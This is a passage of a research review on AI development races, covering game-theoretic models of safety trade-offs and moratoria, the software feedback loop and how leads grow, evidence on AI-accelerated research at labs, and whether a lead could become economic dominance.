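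Knowing how close the race is can make a team less careful about safety. A small cut in safety changes the result only if the race is close, so a team has much more to gain from the cut when it knows the race is close than when it can't tell. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams might sometimes do better to keep their capabilities secret. That would be a reason against letting outside evaluators publish what developers have built.

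*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies equally strong companies that each choose how much of their compute to spend on making their models more capable. It covers the period from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
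| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The row for three racing companies is an assumption Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads. The other rows show how the result would change if that scenario were right. The companies race mainly because each wants to win the market. In the model, a company a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning it, compared with 33% when all three are level. If a head start were half as decisive, three companies would take 29 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49%. A belief that the first builder will win everything therefore makes the race more dangerous, whether or not it is true.

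Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, which sets up audits but no speed limit. In the model, requiring every company to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5% would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The drop is limited because the companies would respond by putting all their remaining compute into capability research.

### Rivals that can react

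*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

The outcome depends on how dangerous and how profitable racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's progress raises its own profits, and β the rate at which it lowers its rival's. If the hazard of racing is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't keep to a safe pace, because either would gain by breaking away. If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, they can keep to a safe pace, and permanent racing is no longer stable, because a firm would gain by changing its behavior alone. Between these values, both a safe pace and permanent racing are stable.

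A leader that keeps to a safe pace slows down or stops while the follower catches up, and then both advance no faster than safety research. If safety research is too far behind, the leader won't wait. In one example from the middle range, a leader whose follower never slows down gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by waiting, so it takes the extra risk for a gain of 1.5%. It would do better by waiting if it expected the follower to slow down after catching up.

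Secrecy makes such an arrangement harder to maintain. If *g* is one half and a firm can hide its progress for six months, it can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed development before its rival reacts. In the middle range, cheating becomes worthwhile if the rival's reaction is delayed long enough, so Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the firms.

The results differ because the teams can do different things with the information. Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level once, so a team that learns the race is close can only respond by taking more risk. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also reward restraint and punish cheating. Real developers revise their plans with every new AI model, so Fudenberg and Koh's setting is probably closer to theirs, and the case for transparency is stronger than Armstrong and colleagues' model implies.

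### Unequal influence

Competitors can also differ in how many others they influence. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates up to about a thousand equally capable developers who race against their neighbors in a network and tend to copy the more successful ones. Each developer either follows safety precautions, which cost money and time, or skips them and works faster. If skipping them leads to a disaster, only the developers who took the risk lose their gains, so the model fits a failed product better than an AI that harms everyone.

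Suppose developers who skip precautions work 1.5 times as fast and can reach the final prize soon. If everyone competes with everyone and the probability of disaster is between 33% and 78%, skipping precautions spreads even though developers would be better off if they all followed them. This problem is much weaker in a network where a few hubs have many connections and most developers have few. It returns almost entirely when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's payoff by its number of connections, so the improvement depends on hubs earning more in total.

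In the simulation, one developer in the largest hub can also make the whole population safe by never skipping precautions. This usually works when the final prize is far off, even if that developer is only 0.1% of the population. The result is encouraging for Anthropic's "race to the top", but the same developer can also stop others from taking risks that would have been worthwhile. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, who know each other's strategies and don't simply copy whoever earns most, the simulation is better evidence that influence matters than that one careful company would be enough.

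### When a moratorium serves both states

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often say that no state would keep to it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, test this with two states that can each race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI. A pausing state takes full precautions, but it can still win, so "pausing" here is closer to very careful development than to a complete halt. The model has four variables:

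- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, is how bad a catastrophe would be for both states, compared with the value of a safe win.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is high when nobody knows what it takes to build superintelligence. The more uncertainty there is, the less a lead guarantees victory.

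If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability *P* = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). The follower prefers to keep a joint pause when:

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × *P* − 1

Suppose the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1). For equal states *P* is 0.5, so each will keep the pause if a catastrophe costs at least 1.6. If one state leads by 0.2, *P* rises to 0.88 and the follower needs a cost of at least 3.6. Together with the formulas for the other choices, this gives the following outcomes:

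| Cost of catastrophe | Equal states | One state leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

When the harm from a catastrophe is set at 2 or 5, equal states have a problem of trust, since each will pause only if it expects the other to. A lead of 0.2 removes this problem by making the leader confident enough to pause even if the follower races. Whether both pause then depends on the follower. If the harm is 2, the follower races alone and wins 38% of the time, which puts the risk of catastrophe at about 6%, compared with 15% if both race. If the harm is 5, the follower pauses too. Inequality therefore makes a moratorium harder to reach when a catastrophe seems only moderately bad, but more secure when it seems very bad.

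A smaller prize or more uncertainty also makes the race safer. Reducing the prize *W* to 0.7 or doubling the uncertainty σ to 0.2 lowers the threshold for equal states from 1.6 to about 0.8.

Safety in a race depends on how bad a catastrophe seems to the people in charge. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, argue that this perceived severity is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the creation of government safety institutes and Biden's 2023 executive order. But Trump has revoked that order, and both he and Xi dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown. The public and many researchers may have become more worried while the two leaders who would have to agree on a moratorium have not.

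### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They start from the racers' own view of the payoffs and change it in three steps:

| | Neither races | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 each |
| Counting the dangers | 3 each | 4 and 0 | 1 each |
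| Doubting a decisive advantage | 3 each | 3 and 0 | 1 each |
| Adding the gains from cooperation | 5 each | 3 and 0 | 1 each |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The last row is a trust dilemma, in which each side does best by holding back if the other also holds back. Katzke and Futerman (2024) had reached a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*. They reasoned that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would also raise the risk of war between great powers.

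Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to a mutual race because they see several separate dangers in it. Making AI do what its developers intend would not prevent someone from misusing it or a rival from starting a preventive war. AI might also help one nuclear power find another's submarines, which would make both quicker to launch. If development is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are also much less useful if a developer can't risk stopping when a model fails them.

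The second step lowers the value of winning, since a rival only slightly behind might be too strong to dominate. The third step adds the benefits states could get from sharing safety research and checking that others keep their promises.

This last step does the most to make holding back worthwhile. In the third row, racing is still never worse for a state than holding back. It scores the same if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. In the last row, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5 instead of 5, the chance would have to be at least two in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so these thresholds are illustrations. But the thresholds show that a state can accept everything the two say about the dangers and still race,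 if it expects little from cooperation.

### The racers' reply

The usual reply is that a rival will build the system anyway. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner calling the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the reasoning as a formula in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone becomes less secure immediately, while the danger of losing control of AI lies in the future.

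Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state can't be certain its rival will race no matter what, and that by racing it makes its rival more likely to race. They don't say what a state should do if it were certain. They also argued in 2025 that no race to AGI had begun, partly because many frontier models were open-weight and staff moved freely between companies and countries. That argument is less convincing now that American developers complain of intense pressure not to slow down, though a race between companies isn't the same as a race between states.

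Racers have a better reply in Armstrong and colleagues' own result. If a lead lets a team be safer, a country could build up a long lead now and use it later to be careful. But teams in the model get their leads by chance, without giving anything up, whereas a team that gets ahead by skipping precautions gives up the safety it hoped to gain. Holding the rival back, for example with export controls on chips, avoids this problem but may make the rival more hostile. It makes the leader safer only if the lead grows proportionally more than the enmity it causes. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity grows from 0.4 to 0.6, the leader's safety stays at 0.5.

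### What the models leave out

In practice, a leader may not know how far ahead it is, because its rivals don't reveal their best internal models. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.6 ahead but believes it is only 0.2 ahead. It chooses a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.6, which doubles the chance of disaster from 40% to 80% for no benefit. If it instead overestimates a lead of 0.2 as 0.6, it chooses a safety level of 0.6, and a follower that knows the true gap overtakes it by choosing a level just under 0.4. A leader that mainly fears losing will prefer to underestimate its lead. The United States made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when many officials feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, although the United States was ahead.

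Real teams also can't simply choose their chance of disaster, as teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model do. Developers don't know how safe a new system is, and some precautions make a system more useful as well as safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of the race, has two equal players who learn about safety at the same fixed rate, so it can't show what happens when the leader is also better at safety. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single decision-maker, but a president who faces an election may care more about the next two years than about the country's long-term interest.

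Perhaps the most important simplification in the models by Armstrong et al. and Roussel et al. is that the race ends when the first system arrives. In reality, the follower could finish a few months later with fewer precautions. The leader's caution would then prevent a disaster only if the leader could also defend everyone against the follower's system or stop the follower from building it. A leader strong enough to do either might also be able to dominate other actors.

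## How a lead grows or shrinks once AI does AI research

The lead held by the developer of the first system can grow or shrink after the system is built. If AI does the research, a better system helps its owner build the next one sooner, which can widen the gap. Followers can narrow the gap by copying the leader's work, stealing it or hiring the people who did it.

### The software feedback loop

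A developer starts the loop by running many copies of its best model as researchers. They look for software improvements, meaning anything that gets more useful work out of the same chips, such as a better training method or a way to run a trained model with less compute. The developer uses the improvements to train a more capable model or to run more copies of the old one. Either way, it has a stronger research workforce the next month without buying more chips. But researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work than the last.

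An equation from the economics of growth combines the two effects. Let *A* be the level of software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of compute, so that research effort rises in step with *A*. Then:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(λ − β)

The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. The parameter β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves, and *k* sets the starting pace, which depends on the developer's compute.

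Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, meaning that the returns to research outweigh the rising difficulty of new ideas, and slows if λ is smaller. Researchers usually write the condition for acceleration as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β is the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles. Bostrom's recalcitrance is a similar idea, but *r* has the advantage that researchers can try to estimate it from past data.

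### What the loop does to a six-month lead

Suppose λ − β is 0.2 and software first doubles in about six months. If *t* is the number of years since AI took over the leader's research, the equation gives:

*A* = (1 − 0.28*t*)^(−5)

A follower that takes the same path six months later falls behind as follows:

| Years since the start | Leader's software | Follower's software | Leader's advantage |
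|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 1 | 2.1 times |
| 1 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 times |
| 2 | 61 | 15 | 4 times |
| 3 | 9,500 | 410 | 23 times |

The lead is six months in every row, but it becomes more valuable because the leader achieves far more in six months late in the process than at the start. The formula reaches infinity after about 3.6 years, so some physical limit would have to slow real growth before then.

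The result depends heavily on *r*. If λ and β are equal and the starting pace is the same, the leader's advantage stays at a factor of about 2 forever. If λ − β is −0.2, the advantage shrinks from a factor of 1.9 after six months to 1.5 after three years.

The illustration also assumes that the follower copies nothing and that neither developer runs short of compute. Unequal compute can matter more than a head start. Suppose two developers start with equally good software, but one has half the compute and therefore does research half as fast. After three years its software has reached only 15, so it is 18 months behind and the leader's software is more than 600 times better. In this case, the lead grows in months as well as in software quality.

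### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody outside the companies can yet estimate *r* well for research done by AI, so the published estimates rely on what human researchers achieved. Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the loop could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips. Some of the best data come from computer vision, where each doubling of research effort produced about 1.4 doublings of training efficiency.

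Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, allowed for values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. The six-month illustration is close to that middle value, with an *r* of 1.25 if λ is 1. At the bottom of the range, the loop would slow down. They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

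A developer with plenty of ideas still has to test them. Training a large model from scratch takes months, and many experiments need a lot of compute. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to finish, thinking infinitely fast would only double the speed of their research. Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so AI might keep shortening the wait.

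A software feedback loop works less well if small experiments are a poor guide to large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new design makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. Past estimates of *r* include gains of this kind, which developers got partly by using more compute. Compute would hardly grow during a software feedback loop, so those estimates are too high.

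Davidson thinks the error is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much. In another example with invented numbers, the measured gain in efficiency over a year falls from 3.3 times to 2.5 times once compute is held fixed. That is about a quarter fewer doublings, enough to lower *r* from 1.2 to 0.9. But the central estimate of *r* is so close to 1 that even a modest correction could determine whether the loop accelerates. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data that would settle this.

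### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the pretraining record of the company's models since GPT-3.5. It uses log-perplexity, or loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

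*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to this record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

AI as a whole isn't necessarily improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although later stages of training made OpenAI's models much better over those years. That slow progress in pretraining makes the recent pace look more dramatic. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that loss leaves out everything a model learns through reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error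 stage after pretraining.

Most of the acceleration may also have had little to do with AI. OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of human research all at once in about March. If so, part of the steep fall came from OpenAI catching up with where it could have been, which it can't repeat. But OpenAI reports that AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models, and Pachocki thinks a rapid series of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

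If the whole field speeds up, a follower can be fewer months behind without having come any closer in capability. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's data and got a loss of 0.819, about 0.06 worse than the OpenAI model's 0.76. Closing that gap takes about four and a half months at the pace of progress since February, but would have taken nearly three years at the earlier pace.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

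METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and they thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. They saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months, but their view of these bottlenecks had changed several times during the project.

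METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from every developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Outsiders can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of the main evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

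Another explanation is that Anthropic adopted a method OpenAI already had. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time developers began training models to reason step by step. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist notes that each company's pace roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and raises the possibility that the second speedup was the same as the first, only later. If so, Anthropic's acceleration is an example of diffusion, in which OpenAI pulled ahead with a new method, and Anthropic learned the method and overtook OpenAI within about two years.

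Evidence from inside OpenAI suggests that AI does a growing but uneven share of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but 35% of those that involved launching one. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months. Because compute is scarce, this suggests that researchers see the agents as more than a minor convenience, but it doesn't measure how much the agents increase output.

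METR found smaller gains in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The two best AI models started from a version that volunteers had already improved many times and could spend up to $10,000 on each attempt, but they sped up training by only 1 and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Those models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, are several releases old. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* similarly argues from newer data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research at OpenAI and Google than benchmarks imply, and that the gap between forecasts and actual use is growing.

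AI is probably already speeding up research at the leading companies, but that doesn't show that *r* is above 1. If a company gives its researchers a better tool every few months and they spend more on running it each time, progress can accelerate for a while even though each doubling of effort brings less than a doubling of software. To tell whether *r* is above 1, outsiders would have to know how fast research effort has grown, and much of that information is secret at Anthropic.

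### Can gradual progress produce a decisive advantage?

In 2019 Kokotajlo challenged a common argument that no single AI project will pull far ahead. On this argument, AI will develop like the industrial revolution, with continuous growth spread over many projects that trade with and steal from each other. So some rival would always be only slightly weaker than the leader, and rivals could form a coalition if the leader became threatening.

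Kokotajlo accepted the comparison but drew a different conclusion. A country with the technology of 1939 would have had an enormous military advantage over the countries of 1910. If AI makes technology advance 10 to 100 times as fast as it did then, those roughly thirty years of progress would take 0.3 to 3 years, and a lead of that length is quite plausible. The leader could preserve its lead by hoarding its innovations, for example by selling what its AI produces without revealing how the AI works.

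The historical comparison has two weaknesses. First, the German army of 1939 would soon have run short of fuel and parts in 1910, because Germany depended on trading partners and supply chains that didn't exist then. An AI developer similarly depends on chips that other companies make. Second, for a six-month lead to be worth thirty years of industrial progress, technology would have to advance 60 times as fast as it did in that period, while METR estimates that AI progress at Anthropic is about twice the company's own earlier pace.

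Another problem is that Kokotajlo's argument fails if leaks speed up as much as technology does, because a tenfold increase in the rate of leaks would cancel out a tenfold increase in the value of each month of lead. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later called one of the original post's key arguments "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version.

A coalition against the leader can pool money and chips, but its members may not trust each other with their best models. If they need a year to agree and the leader needs six months to become unbeatable, they will be too late to stop it.

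### How followers catch up

A thief who copies a trained model gets it without paying for the training run. But the copy doesn't include everything the leader's staff know about building the next model, and the thief needs compute to run it. So a theft can erase a lead in the abilities of released models for a few months but leave most of the leader's other advantages in place.

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, is slower but doesn't require a break-in. Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reports that the US government accuses Chinese developers of extracting abilities from American models this way, which China denies. Developers can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts and hiding their models' reasoning steps. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, DeepSeek is reportedly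 struggling with these defenses. But a leader that sells access to its model has to give customers some answers, and a follower can train on those answers.

Researchers also spread knowledge by publishing it. OpenAI acknowledged that its pretraining record gives competitors a clearer picture of its position. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly because the full evidence could give others "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A developer that wants to help outsiders judge the danger therefore risks helping its rivals. Even without the method, a rival benefits from knowing that something works, because it can stop devoting compute to the alternatives.

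Staff carry knowledge when they change employers. They often can't legally take code or models, but they remember which experiments failed, which can save a new employer months. Anthropic's founders brought such knowledge from OpenAI.

Falling costs limit how long a leader can be the only one able to afford a particular ability, though they don't make a follower equal to the leader, whose costs fall too. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology did. In September, Epoch AI estimated the fall at about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year.

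### How far behind are the followers now?

Measured lags in late 2026 vary with the test:

| Comparison | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model and top closed models, in cybersecurity | 6–7 months behind | Epoch AI, October |
| Open-weight models and the frontier, in general | 3–6 months behind | Mozilla, September |
| Best Chinese and American models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 47 and 65 points | Artificial Analysis, November |
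| Best Chinese model and Anthropic's best on LiveBench | 81.1 and 83.4 points | Bloomberg Intelligence, October |

The cybersecurity result comes from Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Tom's Hardware reports Mozilla's estimate and the Artificial Analysis scores, and suggests that restrictions on distillation and rented chips could lengthen the Chinese lag to nine months. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases because it can't get enough advanced chips.

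According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), the American lead on LiveBench, by contrast, shrank from 15% earlier in the year to about 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The best models already score above 80 on LiveBench's questions, puzzles and tasks, so there may be little room left to show a difference. Artificial Analysis covers a wider range of abilities, but it changed its method shortly before the November comparison in a way that put Chinese models slightly further behind. The scores were also taken at different times, and rankings change quickly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September.

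Chinese models are probably several months behind American ones, a larger gap than a 3% difference suggests. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones. These comparisons leave out the companies' internal models. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need to slow down safely, and nobody had a clear answer.

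### Would a lead last?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri disputes the assumption that a country can gain a lasting lead by removing safety rules. Abiri argues that AI spreads quickly because it is software, and cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that fast, a country that gives up its safeguards gains very little in return.

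The record so far mostly supports Abiri. Despite export controls, followers have kept catching up to where the leaders were a few months earlier. But Abiri's evidence comes from a period when people did most of the research and new methods spread through papers, staff and public products. It can't show how fast methods will spread if a leader's AI invents them internally and the leader never releases them. And if the software feedback loop accelerates, a follower only a few months behind could still have much less capable AI.

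Kokotajlo expects secrets to leak less when AI systems replace human researchers. The developer then has fewer employees for rivals to hire or spies to recruit. Copies of its AI don't change jobs or discuss their work at conferences, and the developer can record everything they do. If the developer also keeps its newest model off the market, rivals can't train on that model's outputs.

A successful theft is also worth more once AI does the research, because the thief gets the whole research workforce in one file instead of one employee's knowledge. A rival with plenty of compute could put that workforce to work at once, but it would catch up with the leader only if the theft were very recent. In the third year of the six-month illustration, a follower that copies the leader's software with a one-month delay still faces a twofold gap, about as large as the gap that a six-month delay produced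 at the start.

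## How a lead in AI could become economic dominance

To turn a lead in AI into economic dominance, a developer or its country has to use its better AI to gain a growing share of the world's output faster than others can copy the technology. Having far better AI than its rivals doesn't automatically give a developer more factories, mines or power plants. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson tentatively concludes that a country could achieve this dominance without attacking or threatening anyone, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

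### Why a larger economy might pull away

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same rate, one that starts eight times the size of the other stays eight times its size.

AI that could do all mental and physical work would change this, because a country could spend its output on making more workers. More workers produce more output, which pays for still more workers, and some of them do research that makes the rest more productive. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with a simple equation:

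*Y* = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is the starting output, *t* is the time in years and *k* is the strength of the feedback. An economy's growth rate is *k* times its output, so doubling its output also doubles its growth rate. Output becomes infinite when *t* reaches 1/(*kY*₀), though a real economy would hit physical limits first.

Take two economies with outputs of 8 and 1, and let the larger one reach its limit in year 40. Then *k* is 1/(8 × 40), or 1/320:

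| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 20 | 16 | 1.07 | 15 |
| 30 | 32 | 1.10 | 29 |
| 35 | 64 | 1.12 | 57 |
| 39 | 320 | 1.14 | 281 |

Under the equation, the larger economy starts out growing at 2.5% a year and the smaller one at 0.3%, although they differ only in size. Real countries don't behave like this, because small ones use the inventions and goods of large ones. Davidson calls the scenario unrealistic in many respects and uses it only as a starting point.

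A footnote to the Forethought essay makes the same point with a smaller head start. Suppose two countries follow the same growth path and the leader's economy is 50% larger. At today's growth of about 3% a year, the leader is 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times the size of the other's. As with a six-month lead in software, the lead stays the same length but produces a much larger gap.

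Standard growth theory gives some support to the idea that growth would accelerate this much, though many economists doubt it. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use a model in which research improves technology and good ideas get harder to find. They calculate that if AI can replace workers, growth keeps accelerating as long as doubling all machines and AI workers would raise output by at least 60% with no change in technology. This requirement is modest because two identical sets of factories and workers should produce nearly twice as much as one.

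Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate how fast the economy could grow without any technological progress. If it costs about $15,000 to build an AI system that does one person's work, an economy that saves 20% of its income could grow by 30% a year just by building more of these systems. The $15,000 comes from a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain does, so it could be far off. They think there is about an even chance that widespread automation, followed by growth above 30% a year, will happen this century.

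### Trading partners and missing inputs

If countries trade, the size of the trading bloc matters rather than the size of any one country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it cut itself off, the countries that produce the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

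*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that the country leading in AI could come to dominate the world economy. According to a footnote, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now about 1 to 3. If that ratio also rose eightfold, to 8 to 3, the United States would produce nearly three quarters of world output. The same rise would give China two thirds.

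Britain's rise is a weak precedent for a single country producing more than half of the world's output. It took four centuries, more than two of them before the industrial revolution, and Britain never came close to half. Britain also started with such a small share that it could increase it while the rest of the world grew normally. A bloc wouldn't need a precedent, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output.

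No country can make everything it needs, and a sudden end to trade would hurt the leader too. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover what ASML knows about printing chips. Davidson argues that a leader with most of the world's output could withstand this. If ending trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would still have more than half of the world's output, and an economy that doubles every year would soon make up the loss. The leader could also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to end it to get a trade deal that preserves its lead.

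The reply assumes that both sides lose about equally. Suppose the leader produces 60% of world output. If its output falls by two-thirds while everyone else's falls by half, each side is left with 20% of the original world output, and the leader has lost its majority. Without trade, the United States would lose access to Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, and the others would lose access to American AI and chip designs, but nobody knows which side would suffer more.

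### Copying the leader

Davidson is less sure that a leader could prevent copying. Japan and China grew quickly in the 20th century partly by adopting technology that others had developed, and AI has also spread this way. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model trained to reason at length, it published a graph showing how the model's performance varied with the compute it used to answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar models much easier to build. Customers can also take robots apart to see how they work.

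If the United States led in AI, its own companies would help to spread the technology. AI would provide abundant mental labor, but most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers are outside the United States. An American company could earn a lot by having its AI direct workers in a German factory. The robots those workers made would be in Germany and could build the next generation there. If several American companies competed for the work, the German factory owner might keep most of the profit.

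Both companies gain from such a deal, but it reduces America's future share of world output, and neither company bears that loss. For the US to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to ban many profitable sales, including sales to other democracies. Davidson thinks a small group might impose such bans if it had seized control of the country and wanted power for its own sake. An American-led bloc might also ban sales to outgrow authoritarian states, by extending the existing controls on chips.

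In the LessWrong comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Kokotajlo argued that copying would be too slow to matter. If AI made American technology advance 100 times as fast, German engineers would still need months to work out how an American robot was made, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention, because people copying a technology start with more clues than its inventors did.

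Kokotajlo and Davidson had been imagining different followers. Kokotajlo's had no comparable AI, while Davidson's could use Chinese AI that was six months behind or buy access to American AI. Davidson then conceded that six months might be too long if AI software improved extremely fast. He estimated that the leader's advantage might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. But he expected followers to get nearly equal AI once software progress slowed, which would give them time to catch up if factories still needed years to multiply.

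Kokotajlo thinks growth in software and industry would overlap, so that the leader would have most of the useful machinery before anyone else had comparable AI. He thinks even Israel could outgrow the rest of the world if it were six months ahead and nobody attacked or blockaded it. Davidson pointed out that a company like ASML could demand a large share of the gains, or wait six months and work with the runner-up. Governments could also tax the factories on their territory. Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligent AI would find ways around ASML, for example by offering its suppliers more money.

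The argument for hopelessly slow copying depends on a speedup far beyond the roughly twofold one that METR estimated for Anthropic.

### Would the winners turn on each other?

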